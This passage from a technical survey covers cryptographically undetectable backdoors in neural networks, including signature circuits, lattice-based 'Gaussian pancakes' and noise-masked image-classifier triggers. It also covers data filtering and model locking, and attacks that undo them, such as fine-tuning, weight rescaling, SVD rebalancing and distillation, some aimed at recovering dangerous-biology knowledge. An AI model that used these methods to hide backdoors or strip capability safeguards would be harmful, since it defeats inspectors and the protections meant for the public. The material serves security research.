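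Reading the weights reveals the signature backdoor, because honest training would not produce a signature-checking circuit. The paper shows that a check based on lattice problems needs only four layers and might look more like part of a trained network, but it does not prove that such a check would escape notice. Someone who finds the circuit still cannot use it, because it contains only the verification key, and finding even one input on which the network differs from the original is as hard as forging a signature. Removing the backdoor is much easier, since the reader can cut the circuit out. The paper's simpler backdoor uses a parity test that contains its own secret, so anyone who reads that network can pass the test.

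### A backdoor in the random numbers

The second construction withstands a full reading of the weights, but it applies to a simpler kind of model. A random-features classifier computes many features of the form cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)), where *gᵢ* is a list of random numbers from a bell curve, *bᵢ* is another random number, and *gᵢ*·*x* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Training never changes these numbers. It sets only the final weights *wᵢ* in

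*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)) ).

The dishonest company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the supposedly random *gᵢ*. These still look like ordinary draws from a bell curve, except that along one secret direction they fall into thin, evenly spaced layers, a pattern cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". The company places the layers so that, for the secret key *k*, the product *gᵢ*·*k* is always very close to a whole number plus a half.

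Adding *k* to an input therefore shifts every cosine by some number of full turns plus a half turn, which reverses its sign. If *gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ* is 0.1, for example, the feature is cos(2π × 0.1), or 0.81. If *gᵢ*·*k* is 3.5, the feature for the altered input is cos(2π × 3.6), or −0.81. Because every feature changes sign, their weighted sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite label.

An inspector who knew the secret direction would see the layers at once. Finding them without it is called the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. An efficient solution would also give a way to solve certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers and have based new encryption standards on them. A spectral detector that found the backdoor would efficiently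 solve Continuous Learning With Errors, so Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that no such detector can work if the lattice problems are hard.

The bank could demand proof that the company ran the training procedure correctly and still receive a backdoored model, unless the proof also covered the random numbers. However, this backdoor is easy to replicate, because anyone who sees an input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to get the key.

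The researchers describe a similar backdoor for a network with one hidden layer of random weights. It relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that some data vary slightly more than expected along a direction involving only a few coordinates. In both cases, training does not change the random first layer. Training changes every layer in most practical networks, and the researchers left open whether such a backdoor could survive that.

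### A working version

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, September 2026) describes a working version built with ordinary scientific software. The main classifier computed 1,200 random features from 64 input numbers. It scored 68.8% on clean data, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. Adding the key to an input reversed the label 86.9% of the time at first, and at least 99.8% after the researchers made one setting stricter. A random fake key reversed it about half the time.

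Six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the outputs, found no significant difference between the backdoored model and a clean one. They also found none between two clean models, which suggests that they raise few false alarms but does not show that they would catch a real difference. The layers, which are plainly visible to anyone who has the key, are a real difference that the tests missed.

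A more specialized test might find the layers in a model this small. Collins and colleagues used at most 128 inputs and 40 secret coordinates to keep the computation manageable, and they caution that nobody has shown the underlying problem to be hard at these sizes. Their experiment confirms that the mechanism works, but the argument that it is undetectable still depends on the mathematics. They add that a log of inputs might reveal when the backdoor is used, because every altered input contains the same offset.

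### Extending the proofs to deeper networks

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extend white-box undetectability to neural networks of any depth by adding obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it still runs but its code reveals little. They prove that a company can plant a white-box undetectable and non-replicable backdoor in any network it obfuscates after training. The proof assumes that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist.

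But the theorem shows only that an inspector cannot tell an obfuscated network with a backdoor from an obfuscated network without one. It does not cover an inspector who expects an ordinary trained network and could reject an obfuscated circuit for that reason alone. The method extends to language models, given a suitable way of hiding messages in text, but all the results are theoretical.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (July 2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that this kind of obfuscation is far too slow for practical use and that the honest models are contrived. Their own backdoor hides in deep networks without obfuscation and is *statistically* undetectable, meaning that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether a network contains it.

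The proof covers networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a random matrix *A* that stays fixed during training and compresses *n* input numbers into *m* numbers. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the inspector's advantage is then at most √(*m*/*n*). If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, the bound is 0.1, and an inspector who saw equal numbers of clean and backdoored models would be right at most 55% of the time.

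This backdoor lets the key's holder make two different inputs produce nearly the same output, rather than reverse labels, and could cause a false match in a security system. The key is a list *z* of 1s and −1s for which *Az* is almost zero, so the network's output for *x* + *z* is nearly the same as for *x*. Choosing a matrix *A* to suit a secret *z* is easy, but finding such a *z* for a given *A* is hard if lattice problems are hard. The key's holder can produce far closer matches than anyone else, by a factor that grows roughly as 2 to the power *n*/*m*.

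In a trial on pictures of clothing, the network placed an altered picture of an ankle boot much closer to the original than it placed a picture of another ankle boot. The researchers also suggest a benign use, in which the model's creator reveals *z* to prove who trained it.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the 2022 random-features backdoor. An attacker without the key can efficiently find changes that fool the model at least as well as those made with the key, so a secret can be perfectly hidden without giving its holder any special power.

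### Backdoors in modern image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 apply these ideas to networks that people use. Choudhary and colleagues alter the last layers of an already trained classifier so that a trigger makes it assign any picture to one chosen class. The changes lie along secret directions that involve only a few coordinates, and added random noise masks them.

The weights of an ordinary trained network follow no known distribution, so the researchers compare the backdoored model with a reference model, the original network with only the noise added. They prove that telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA. They also prove that the reference gives the same answers as the original if the original's top choice is far enough ahead of the others. They argue that any sound detector must therefore call the reference clean, and so cannot reliably catch the backdoored model.

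Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that such a reference is not a naturally occurring model. A test that recognized the added noise would flag both the reference and the backdoored model. It would be unsound in Choudhary and colleagues' sense, because it would reject a harmless model. But honest developers rarely add noise to finished weights, so a site that hosts models might accept that error.

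Choudhary and colleagues tested three kinds of network on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 93.5% of images for a ResNet-18 and on more than 99% for a small convolutional network and a vision transformer. The detectors Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average advantage of 0.12, meaning they would be right 56% of the time if half the models were clean.

The backdoor also lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. This suggests that the guarantee, which describes what happens as networks grow, does not fully apply at these sizes. If the noise alone changes no answers, as the proof requires, someone who knew the original's accuracy could detect a loss of several points by testing on enough labelled pictures.

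Eggen and colleagues build a backdoor from directions that a trained network already has in its activations. Any classifier that can tell cats from dogs, for example, must have a direction that leads from one to the other. Their method strengthens such a direction in the final layer so that a trigger can push pictures of one class into another. They reduce the inspector's task to choosing between two unknown distributions of weights, and conjecture but do not prove that this is infeasible.

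They tested a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on photographs and medical images, and reported high success rates with negligible loss of accuracy. The backdoor resisted five defences, including fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that clean images rarely activate and then retrains the network. No defence removed it without making the model unusable. These tests assume the inspector has no clean copy of the model. An inspector with one could compare the final layers directly.

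### Catching a trigger in use

An inspector who cannot find a backdoor in a model may still be able to catch it when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who has both the model and one suspicious input. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function *f* and a distribution of inputs.
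2. Chance picks a trigger *t* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*′ that disagrees with *f* on *t*, but on no more than a small share ε of all inputs. Both functions must belong to the same class, such as decision trees of a certain size.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*′ with *t*, each half the time, and must say which.

The defender has a chance only because the trigger is chosen at random. Otherwise the attacker could swap the roles of the two functions, and there would be no way to tell which was the original.

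With unlimited computing power, the defender's success depends on the class's VC dimension, *d*, which is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. If the backdoor affects a share ε of inputs, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus some multiple of *d*ε, or one half if that is larger. The defender therefore wins almost every time when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. Because the VC dimension also determines how many examples someone needs to learn a function from the class, Christiano and colleagues conclude that defence without limits on computation is exactly as hard as learning.

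The defender wins by relearning the function. It collects the model's outputs on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, uses them to predict the output on the suspicious input, and compares the prediction with the model's actual output. The sample has at most a 20% chance of including an input whose output the backdoor changed. Repeating the procedure with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes such inputs unlikely to affect the result.

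With limited computing power, any class that is efficient to learn is also efficient to defend, by the same method. Some classes are efficient to defend but not to learn, so defence is strictly easier than learning. The proof of this second result applies to programs that can all consult the same enormous table of random answers. The result is only conjectured for ordinary programs that are efficient to run.

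In a decision tree, a defender can detect a backdoor's trigger without relearning anything. Suppose a tree asks yes-or-no questions about random bits and has 1,000 leaves. A random input has about one chance in a million of reaching any particular leaf that is 20 questions deep, so it goes that deep or deeper at most 0.1% of the time. Suppose also that a backdoor changes the answer for at most one input in a trillion. The trigger follows one path through the original tree and another through the backdoored tree, and every input that follows both paths gets the changed answer. Such inputs can be that rare only if the two paths contain at least 40 questions between them. The path through the original almost certainly has fewer than 20, so the path through the backdoored tree has more than 20, and the defender can detect the trigger by counting them.

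If one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all logic circuits of moderate size. An attacker can then hide a single changed answer so well that a defender who has both the circuit and the trigger does hardly better than guessing. Neural networks can reproduce any such circuit, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for every possible network. Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but that trained networks might be obfuscated in a looser sense.

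### Why a hidden backdoor is not a lock

Unlike a backdoored model, which behaves normally on almost every input, a locked model must fail on almost every input that lacks the secret. Anyone who sends it a few ordinary questions will notice. Relearning the function from the available answers would not help an attacker, because nearly all of them are bad.

An owner could try to reverse the arrangement, so that the model gives bad answers by default and good ones only with a valid signature. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) describes a system that does this. The user supplies a signing key with each batch of pictures, the system uses it to sign part of one picture, and a verifier checks the signature. With a valid key, the classifier scored 92.26% on CIFAR-10 and 80.11% on ImageNet. With an invalid one, it scored 9.91% and 0.09%.

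The researchers state that the scheme strictly requires black-box access. The classifier is complete without the verifier, so someone with the weights can disconnect the verifier as they could a password check. Ngo and colleagues use the same verifier for a watermark and prove the watermark survives any change to the classifier. But the proof assumes the verifier stays in place, and a thief would remove it rather than change the classifier.

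Goldwasser and colleagues also prove in the 2022 paper that an owner can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes it. The rewrite adds one layer and modestly increases the network's size. It builds in enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect on the output, so every gradient is zero, whatever the data and loss function. The researchers had in mind a customer who trains a model further without examining it. The rewrite may not stop a thief, who could notice that fine-tuning did nothing, look for the redundancy, remove it and fine-tune what was left.

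The hidden behaviours are also much simpler than an ability like programming. The table shows what each secret does and which honest model the researchers used for comparison.

| Backdoor | What the secret's holder can do | Honest model for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature | Choose the label | The same classifier without the check |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Reverse the label | The same training with genuine random numbers |
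| Kalavasis and colleagues | Choose the label | An obfuscated network without a backdoor |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Make two inputs look alike | The same training with a genuine random matrix |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Send any picture to one class | The original network with added noise |
| Eggen and colleagues | Move pictures from one class to another | An ordinary trained network |

None of these secrets makes the network compute anything new. The holder of the signing key, for example, already knows which label they want and writes it into the message. But a user with the key to a locked model wants an answer they don't know, so the model must contain the means of computing it.

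A 2021 construction by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, which Goldwasser and colleagues contrast with their own, is closer to a lock in that it is right on its training data and wrong on everything else. It is an obfuscated program that looks the same to an inspector as a model that works well in general. But no secret could make it give good answers outside the training data, because the program doesn't contain any.

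Undetectability also protects against a different attacker from the one who attacks a lock. It stops an inspector from learning whether a second behaviour exists, but someone attacking a lock often knows that already, because the owner advertises the withheld ability to paying customers. This attacker wants to recover the ability, and Greenblatt and colleagues' attack on password locks showed that this may not require finding the secret or where the two behaviours are joined in the model.

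White-box undetectability could protect an ability if the honest model used for comparison had never had it. If an attacker fine-tuned both models on the same few examples and the locked model then did noticeably better on a test, the attacker would have an efficient way to tell the two apart, which undetectability rules out. The attacker would therefore gain nothing by stealing the locked model instead of using the honest one, even if the owner had announced the lock.

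None of the backdoors in the table meets this condition, because each honest model can already do the task. El Feghali and colleagues ran a small test of the right kind, checking whether a tiered model relearned its hidden biographies faster than models that had never seen them learned them. It did not, but the test covered only arbitrary facts, and the tiered model's weights still revealed some information about the key.

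## What an attacker who holds the weights can extract

Suppose an owner publishes a model's weights but wants only authorized users to have one ability, such as advanced virology. A short argument suggests that this restriction cannot last. If the ability is absent from the weights, an attacker has to train the model to gain it, but authorized users don't have it either. If it is present but encrypted, it is safe until someone has the key, who can then decrypt it and pass it on. If it is present but switched off, a little training may turn it on, as training on a few good answers did for password-locked models.

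How much this matters depends on the resources an attacker needs. Training an absent ability might take a lot of resources or almost none, and unlocking an existing one might take a lot if the owner prepares the weights well. Researchers have measured several of these requirements.

### Leaving the ability out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing text related to biological threats. They drew up a blocklist of technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stronger filter removed every training document containing at least two of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

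The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about dangerous biology. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, so the result doesn't show whether the filtered models would withstand a more determined attacker.

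A gentler test separates missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken models quickly recovered their knowledge of dangerous biology, while the filtered models gained none. General articles were very unlikely to have taught the subject, so the circuit-broken models must still have had the knowledge.

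Filtered models can use knowledge supplied in the prompt, and they did well on questions about dangerous biology when given the abstract of a paper containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence or combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

This weakness also lets the owner control access with something like a key. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive texts in a database and connect it to the model only for trusted users. That could work on the company's own server, but if customers ran the model themselves, any of them could copy the database.

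### What relearning costs

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing computation by a factor of only about 30.

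These factors describe the model before an attack and are of little use in estimating the effort an attack would take. A model that already knows English and biology may need very little medical text to catch up. *DETER* measures how much text is needed for filtering and for two more active methods, at four model sizes.

Both active methods start from the same document filter. One, RMU, pushes a finished model's activations for medical text towards a random vector. The other, DETER's own, takes one step of gradient ascent after every 50 ordinary steps of the original training, using some of the medical text that the filter removed. This makes the model worse at predicting that text.

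The table shows how much medical text an attacker had to fine-tune the model on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. The text came from PubMed, a library of medical papers, and the amounts are in thousands of tokens.

| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | Document filter with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130 | 160 | 170 | 390 |
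| 224 million | 120 | 180 | 170 | 470 |
| 521 million | 120 | 180 | 160 | 1,580 |
| 1.03 billion | 100 | 230 | 150 | 2,090 |

After document filtering, the largest model needed about 100,000 tokens to catch up. That is about the length of a short novel, and about 1/200,000 of the roughly 20 billion tokens it had originally trained on. Suppression raised this fraction to about 1/10,000, and its advantage over document filtering grew with the size of the model. Suppression did little harm to performance on general text but damaged the model's knowledge of biology more than document filtering did.

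These figures probably make relearning look easier than it is. The unfiltered model had learned medicine from web pages, so the attacker's PubMed papers taught the filtered model their style as well as their medical content, and predicting a paper's next word is a different task from answering medical questions. The choice of test may explain much of why DETER's filtered models caught up after 100,000 tokens while those of O'Brien and colleagues, who measured answers to questions about dangerous biology, still resisted after 300 million. On medical questions, in a longer attack on DETER's two largest models, suppression outperformed document filtering throughout but ended level with token filtering.

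Tamper-resistant training more often means changing a finished model so that later fine-tuning works badly, for example by simulating the attack in advance, as SOPHON does. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best resist only several hundred. Most figures for filtering and suppression also come from the researchers who developed those methods.

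### When absent knowledge is one step away

One outside test has cast doubt on the filtered models' resistance to tampering. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rescaled some of the weights in the models released by O'Brien and colleagues before attacking them. A language model's attention heads compare words by multiplying two lists of numbers, called queries and keys (unrelated to secret keys). Multiplying all the query weights by 8 and dividing all the key weights by 8 leaves every product, and therefore every answer, the same, but it changes how far each training step moves the model.

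Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the models on questions about dangerous biology for 293 steps. The unfiltered model then answered 68.9% of its training questions correctly, and the filtered one 58.5%. With the rescaling, the filtered model reached 69.3%. A different rescaling increased the number of steps the unfiltered model needed to reach 60% from 125 to 225. The filtered model as released needed 150.

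They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance after allowing for scaling. Their results on new questions are less clear. The unfiltered model scored 60.0%, the filtered one 45.3% and the rescaled filtered one 54.0%, so rescaling closed about 60% of the gap. They also sped up only the filtered model in the main comparison, although the unfiltered one might have benefited too.

Their theoretical point is better supported. Proving that a model contains no information about a task does not prove that the task is slow to learn. Consider a model that receives a number *x*, either 1 or −1, and should output the same number. It computes *ax*, and its owner releases it with *a* = 0, so the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the right answer. The loss is ½(*a* − 1)², whose slope at *a* = 0 is −1, so one training step of size 1 sets *a* to 1, after which the model is always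 right. How well a model resists retraining depends on what the rest of the model can already do and on how training changes it.

### Encryption and the hope of obfuscation

Encryption stops protecting an ability once a customer can decrypt the model, as with Deep-Lock. Obfuscation might solve this by letting customers run a program that they cannot usefully read. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2001) defines an ideal version. An obfuscator turns a program *P* into a program O(*P*) that computes the same function. O(*P*) is a *virtual black box* if anyone who can efficiently compute something from its code could also efficiently compute it by sending inputs to *P* and seeing the outputs. A thief who stole a model obfuscated in this way would get no more from the file than a user of a hosted service gets.

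Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. The idea of the proof resembles a password check. Pick two long random strings, α and β, and write two programs:

- *C* outputs β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise.
- *D* takes another program as its input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only send queries will almost never guess α, so *C* seems to output 0 every time. They also can't write a program that makes *D* output 1. But someone who has any working code for *C* can feed it to *D* and get a 1, even if the code is scrambled, because it still turns α into β. The full proof combines the two programs into one and handles circuits whose inputs have a fixed size. For the programs it constructs, anyone with working code can reconstruct the original source.

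The result also covers obfuscators that preserve the function only approximately. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it extends to threshold circuits of fixed depth, which are close relatives of neural networks with a fixed number of layers. Neural networks are therefore not too simple for the result to apply. But the proof uses contrived programs, and the theorem leaves open whether someone could obfuscate a particular useful program, such as an image classifier.

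Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees only that, if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. Some of the undetectable backdoors rely on this strong form of obfuscation. For a locked model, this guarantee doesn't directly establish what a customer with the password could learn about the weights.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) found no method that was both secure and usable. The techniques in commercial tools make code harder to follow but don't guarantee security, while the provably secure methods, which date from 2013, were far too slow. The theoretical standard requires only that the program's size and running time grow by no more than some fixed power. If the power were two, a network that needs a billion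 operations for each answer would need a billion billion after obfuscation. In July 2026, cryptographers still described provably secure obfuscation of neural networks as impractical.

### Releasing a message on a secret condition

Some useful programs are easier to obfuscate. *Lockable Obfuscation* (Goyal, Koppula and Waters, 2017) showed how to obfuscate a program that releases a fixed message when a secret condition holds. The owner chooses a program *P*, a lock value α and a message *m*. On input *x*, the obfuscated program outputs *m* if *P*(*x*) = α and otherwise rejects. Another team reached a similar result the same year and called such programs "compute-and-compare" programs.

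The security proof assumes that Learning With Errors, the problem of recovering a secret from many slightly wrong linear equations, is hard. This is a standard assumption in cryptography, and the hardness of a related problem hides the random-features backdoor. Goyal, Koppula and colleagues state in *On Perfect Correctness in (Lockable) Obfuscation* that if the owner picks α at random, independently of *P* and *m*, nobody can efficiently distinguish the obfuscated program from a dummy. The code then reveals neither the condition nor the message.

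A lockable program releases one message, fixed in advance, whereas a practical network has to give customers a different answer to every question. The owner could make that message, *m*, the key to an encrypted model, but the first person to meet the condition would then have the whole model.

The condition must also be hard to guess. Kluczniak's *Lockable Obfuscation from Circularly Insecure Fully Homomorphic Encryption* requires α to have high entropy, meaning that it must remain unpredictable even to someone who knows *P*. A long password meets this requirement, but a rule such as "the input is a photograph and not a sketch" does not, because its outcome is only yes or no and anyone can supply a photograph. Lockable obfuscation therefore does not protect locks that authorize a kind of data.

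### What queries still teach

Even a perfect virtual black box answers queries, and a user can learn from the answers. *On White-Box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (Saxena and Wyseur, 2008) defines a family of programs as *learnable* if an efficient algorithm can reconstruct a program in it from queries alone, with a reasonable chance of success. The family is *approximately learnable* if the algorithm can produce a program that has a reasonable chance of agreeing with the original on a random input.

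The strictest version of the ideal requires that someone with only query access could write an imitation that nobody can distinguish from the obfuscated program. For ordinary deterministic programs, this is possible only if the family is approximately learnable, which means that queries alone would reveal much of the program. Anyone could test the imitation by running it on a random input and comparing its answer with the original's. To pass, the imitation has to give the right answer, so whoever wrote it from queries has already learned the function.

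Trained networks are often learnable in this practical sense, as the copies made by query extraction show. Suppose an owner sold a perfectly obfuscated classifier that required a password. A customer with the password could use it to label millions of pictures at home, then train an ordinary, unobfuscated copy on those labels. A hosted service can limit queries or ban an account, but the owner of a model that runs on the customer's machine could do neither.

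### Making all training expensive

An owner who can neither leave the ability out nor encrypt it might try to make the model harder to train further. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, a paper from Apple, call this model locking. Shi and colleagues use the term differently, for methods that tie a model's quality to a secret, as password locks do. In the Apple paper, anyone can use the model without a key, and the aim is to stop people from adapting it.

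Their definition starts from an ordinary model *f* and a published version *g*. The attacker has *g*'s weights and knows how the owner made them, but not any random choices the owner kept secret. The method achieves model locking with cost factor κ, which must be greater than 1, if it meets two conditions:

1. On every task, *g*'s loss exceeds *f*'s by less than a small amount ε.
2. For every task and every level of performance, the cheapest way of getting *g* to that level costs at least κ times as much as the cheapest way of getting *f* there.

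Compute is measured in GPU-hours and includes failed attempts to find settings that work. If adapting *f* takes 100 GPU-hours and κ is 6, then every possible attack on *g* must take at least 600.

There is a limit to how much compute a lock can force an attacker to use, because the attacker can ignore the weights and train a new model, or distil one from *g*'s answers. If distilling a comparable model takes 50,000 GPU-hours, κ cannot exceed 500 in this example. The same limit applies to suppression and every other defence of published weights.

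### A lock that linear algebra undoes

A tempting way to make training harder is to change the weights without changing what the model computes. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a matrix *W*₁ and then by *W*₂, with nothing in between. The owner picks an invertible matrix *A* and publishes *AW*₁ and *W*₂*A*⁻¹ instead. The product is the same, because

(*W*₂*A*⁻¹)(*AW*₁) = *W*₂*W*₁.

A two-by-two diagonal matrix can be written as its two diagonal entries. Let *W*₁ and *W*₂ both be (2, 1), so their product is (4, 1), and let *A* be (100, 0.01). The owner publishes *AW*₁ = (200, 0.01) and *W*₂*A*⁻¹ = (0.02, 100), whose product is still (4, 1).

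Training now goes badly because adding 0.001 to the 0.02 changes the first entry of the product by 0.2, while adding 0.001 to the 200 changes it by only 0.00002. A step small enough for the first weight barely moves the second. Sakamoto and colleagues analyse a simpler case, in which the owner divides one matrix by *a* and multiplies the other by *a*. They prove that a lower bound on the condition number, a standard measure of this imbalance, grows as *a*⁴. When they set *a* to 100 in a small experiment, plain gradient descent diverged or stalled. Adam, the adaptive optimizer most developers use, still converged, but more slowly.

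An attacker can remove the imbalance without knowing *A*:

1. Multiply the two published matrices to get *M* = *W*₂*W*₁, here (4, 1).
2. Compute the singular value decomposition *M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, a standard way of writing any matrix as a rotation, a stretch and another rotation (counting reflections as rotations). Here *U* and *V* leave everything in place, and Σ is (4, 1).
3. Split the stretch evenly, and use *U*Σ^½ and Σ^½*V*ᵀ as the new matrices. Both are (2, 1).

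The result depends only on the product, so the owner's choice of *A* makes no difference. In this example the attacker recovers the original matrices. In general the new pair differs from the original, but it is evenly balanced, which is all the attacker needs. The same weakness affects locks that rescale or reorder neurons without changing the model's output. Tiered language models also rearrange their weights, but their swaps change what the model computes, so this attack does not undo them.

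### Why training a lock may defeat itself

If simple changes are easy to reverse, an owner might use training to find weights that behave as before but are hard to train further. Sakamoto and colleagues call this approach self-defeating. The owner has to use optimization to find weights from which optimization fails, and an attacker can compute the same gradients the owner used.

One experiment used a two-layer classifier of handwritten digits as a small version of the problem. The training objective was to keep the outputs fixed while moving the weights as far as possible from their starting values or, in other runs, while making the loss as sharply curved as possible. The runs covered 29 balances between the two aims and three learning rates. In every run, gradient descent failed to get far without changing the outputs, although the owner could have reached suitable weights by rescaling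 the two layers by hand.

This is evidence of a difficulty, but it doesn't prove that such locks must fail. The network was tiny, neither goal is a direct measure of how hard a model is to fine-tune, and an owner can spend far more on optimization than the attacker can. DETER's gradient ascent also makes later training harder, but it doesn't require the model to behave as before.

### How DLR-Lock makes backpropagation costly

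Sakamoto and colleagues' own method, DLR-Lock, depends on a difference between running a model and training it. A model that is only producing output can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. Training has to store or recompute them because backpropagation, which computes how to change the weights, works backwards from the output and needs them again.

DLR-Lock therefore makes the model much deeper without making it bigger. It replaces each feed-forward module with a chain of thin layers, each of which computes

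*h*ᵢ₊₁ = *h*ᵢ + αᵢ*U*ᵢσ(*V*ᵢ norm(*h*ᵢ)).

Here *h*ᵢ is a list of *d* numbers, *V*ᵢ compresses it to a much shorter list of *r* numbers, σ is a simple function, *U*ᵢ expands the result back to *d* numbers, and αᵢ is a learned weight. "Norm" rescales the list to a standard size. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, *r* was 32, and each chain had 140 to 150 layers and about as many parameters as the module it replaced. Training must store at least one full list of *d* numbers for every layer of every chain. For an attacker who stores everything, memory use grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*r*.

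The owner first trains each chain separately to imitate the module it replaces, then trains all the chains together to match the original model's predictions. Because the imitation was imperfect, the score fell from 40.3% to 36.8% on MMLU, a test of many subjects, and from 55.9% to 50.7% on a set of easy science questions. Longer chains also take longer to run. With specially written code, a larger model with 8 billion parameters took 22% longer to read a prompt of 32,768 tokens, and more than twice as long to read one of 1,024 tokens.

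### How it held up under attack

Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the locked and original versions of Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia articles. At the highest of four learning rates, the locked model's training broke down. At its best rate, it stopped improving early and needed 4.8 times as many tokens as the original to reach the same loss. It also had to recompute activations to fit in memory, which added a third to the computation. Together, these mean the locked model needed 6.4 times as much computation as the original. Its measured GPU time was 109 times as long, but that includes slow code that an attacker could partly improve.

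An attacker might adapt to the defence by freezing the chains and training only the rest of the model, but this doesn't avoid the overhead, because the rescaling step in each layer still needs its stored input. Training small adapters instead of the full weights never matched the original model.

The most serious attack reverses the lock by training an ordinary module to imitate each chain. Sakamoto and colleagues found that this takes about as much training as applying the lock did. They consider that a lot, but applying the lock took only about 2 billion tokens for the first stage and 0.8 billion for the second, while developers train such models on trillions. The attack also has to be done only once, after which anyone can download the unlocked copy and fine-tune it with the usual amount of compute. The researchers locked Qwen3, a model they had not trained, using a public collection of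 web text that an attacker could also use. This weakens their argument that efficient recovery needs text close to the owner's private training data.

DLR-Lock hinders all fine-tuning, including a hospital's attempt to adapt a model to its own records. On its own, it does not restrict which inputs the model works on or withhold any capability. An owner could combine it with a password lock so that unlocking takes more GPU time, but the total may still be small. If unlocking an ordinary password-locked model took ten minutes on one GPU, even a factor of 109 would raise that to only about 18 hours. No published work appears to have tested the combination.

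### Abilities that fit none of the three cases

The argument by cases assumes that an ability is either in the weights or not. Rathi and Radford give GPT-2 as an early counterexample. OpenAI trained it on English documents with only scraps of French, yet users could get basic French out of it. A filter that removed French documents would have left those scraps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises the same concern about dangerous abilities. Larger models may need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example, and they may infer dangerous knowledge from innocent text. Some abilities, such as attacking and defending computer systems, also overlap too much to separate.

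Obfuscation would fall between encryption and switching off, because a customer could run the program but not retrain it. Tiered language models are also hard to classify, because the file contains their private knowledge unencrypted but in the wrong order.

The weights are better judged by whether they give an attacker a head start over a similar model that never had the ability than by whether the ability is present in them. DETER's largest suppressed model needed 20 times as much medical text as the filtered model, which had never read the removed documents, so it was a worse starting point. An attacker could avoid that handicap by fine-tuning any other open model of similar quality.
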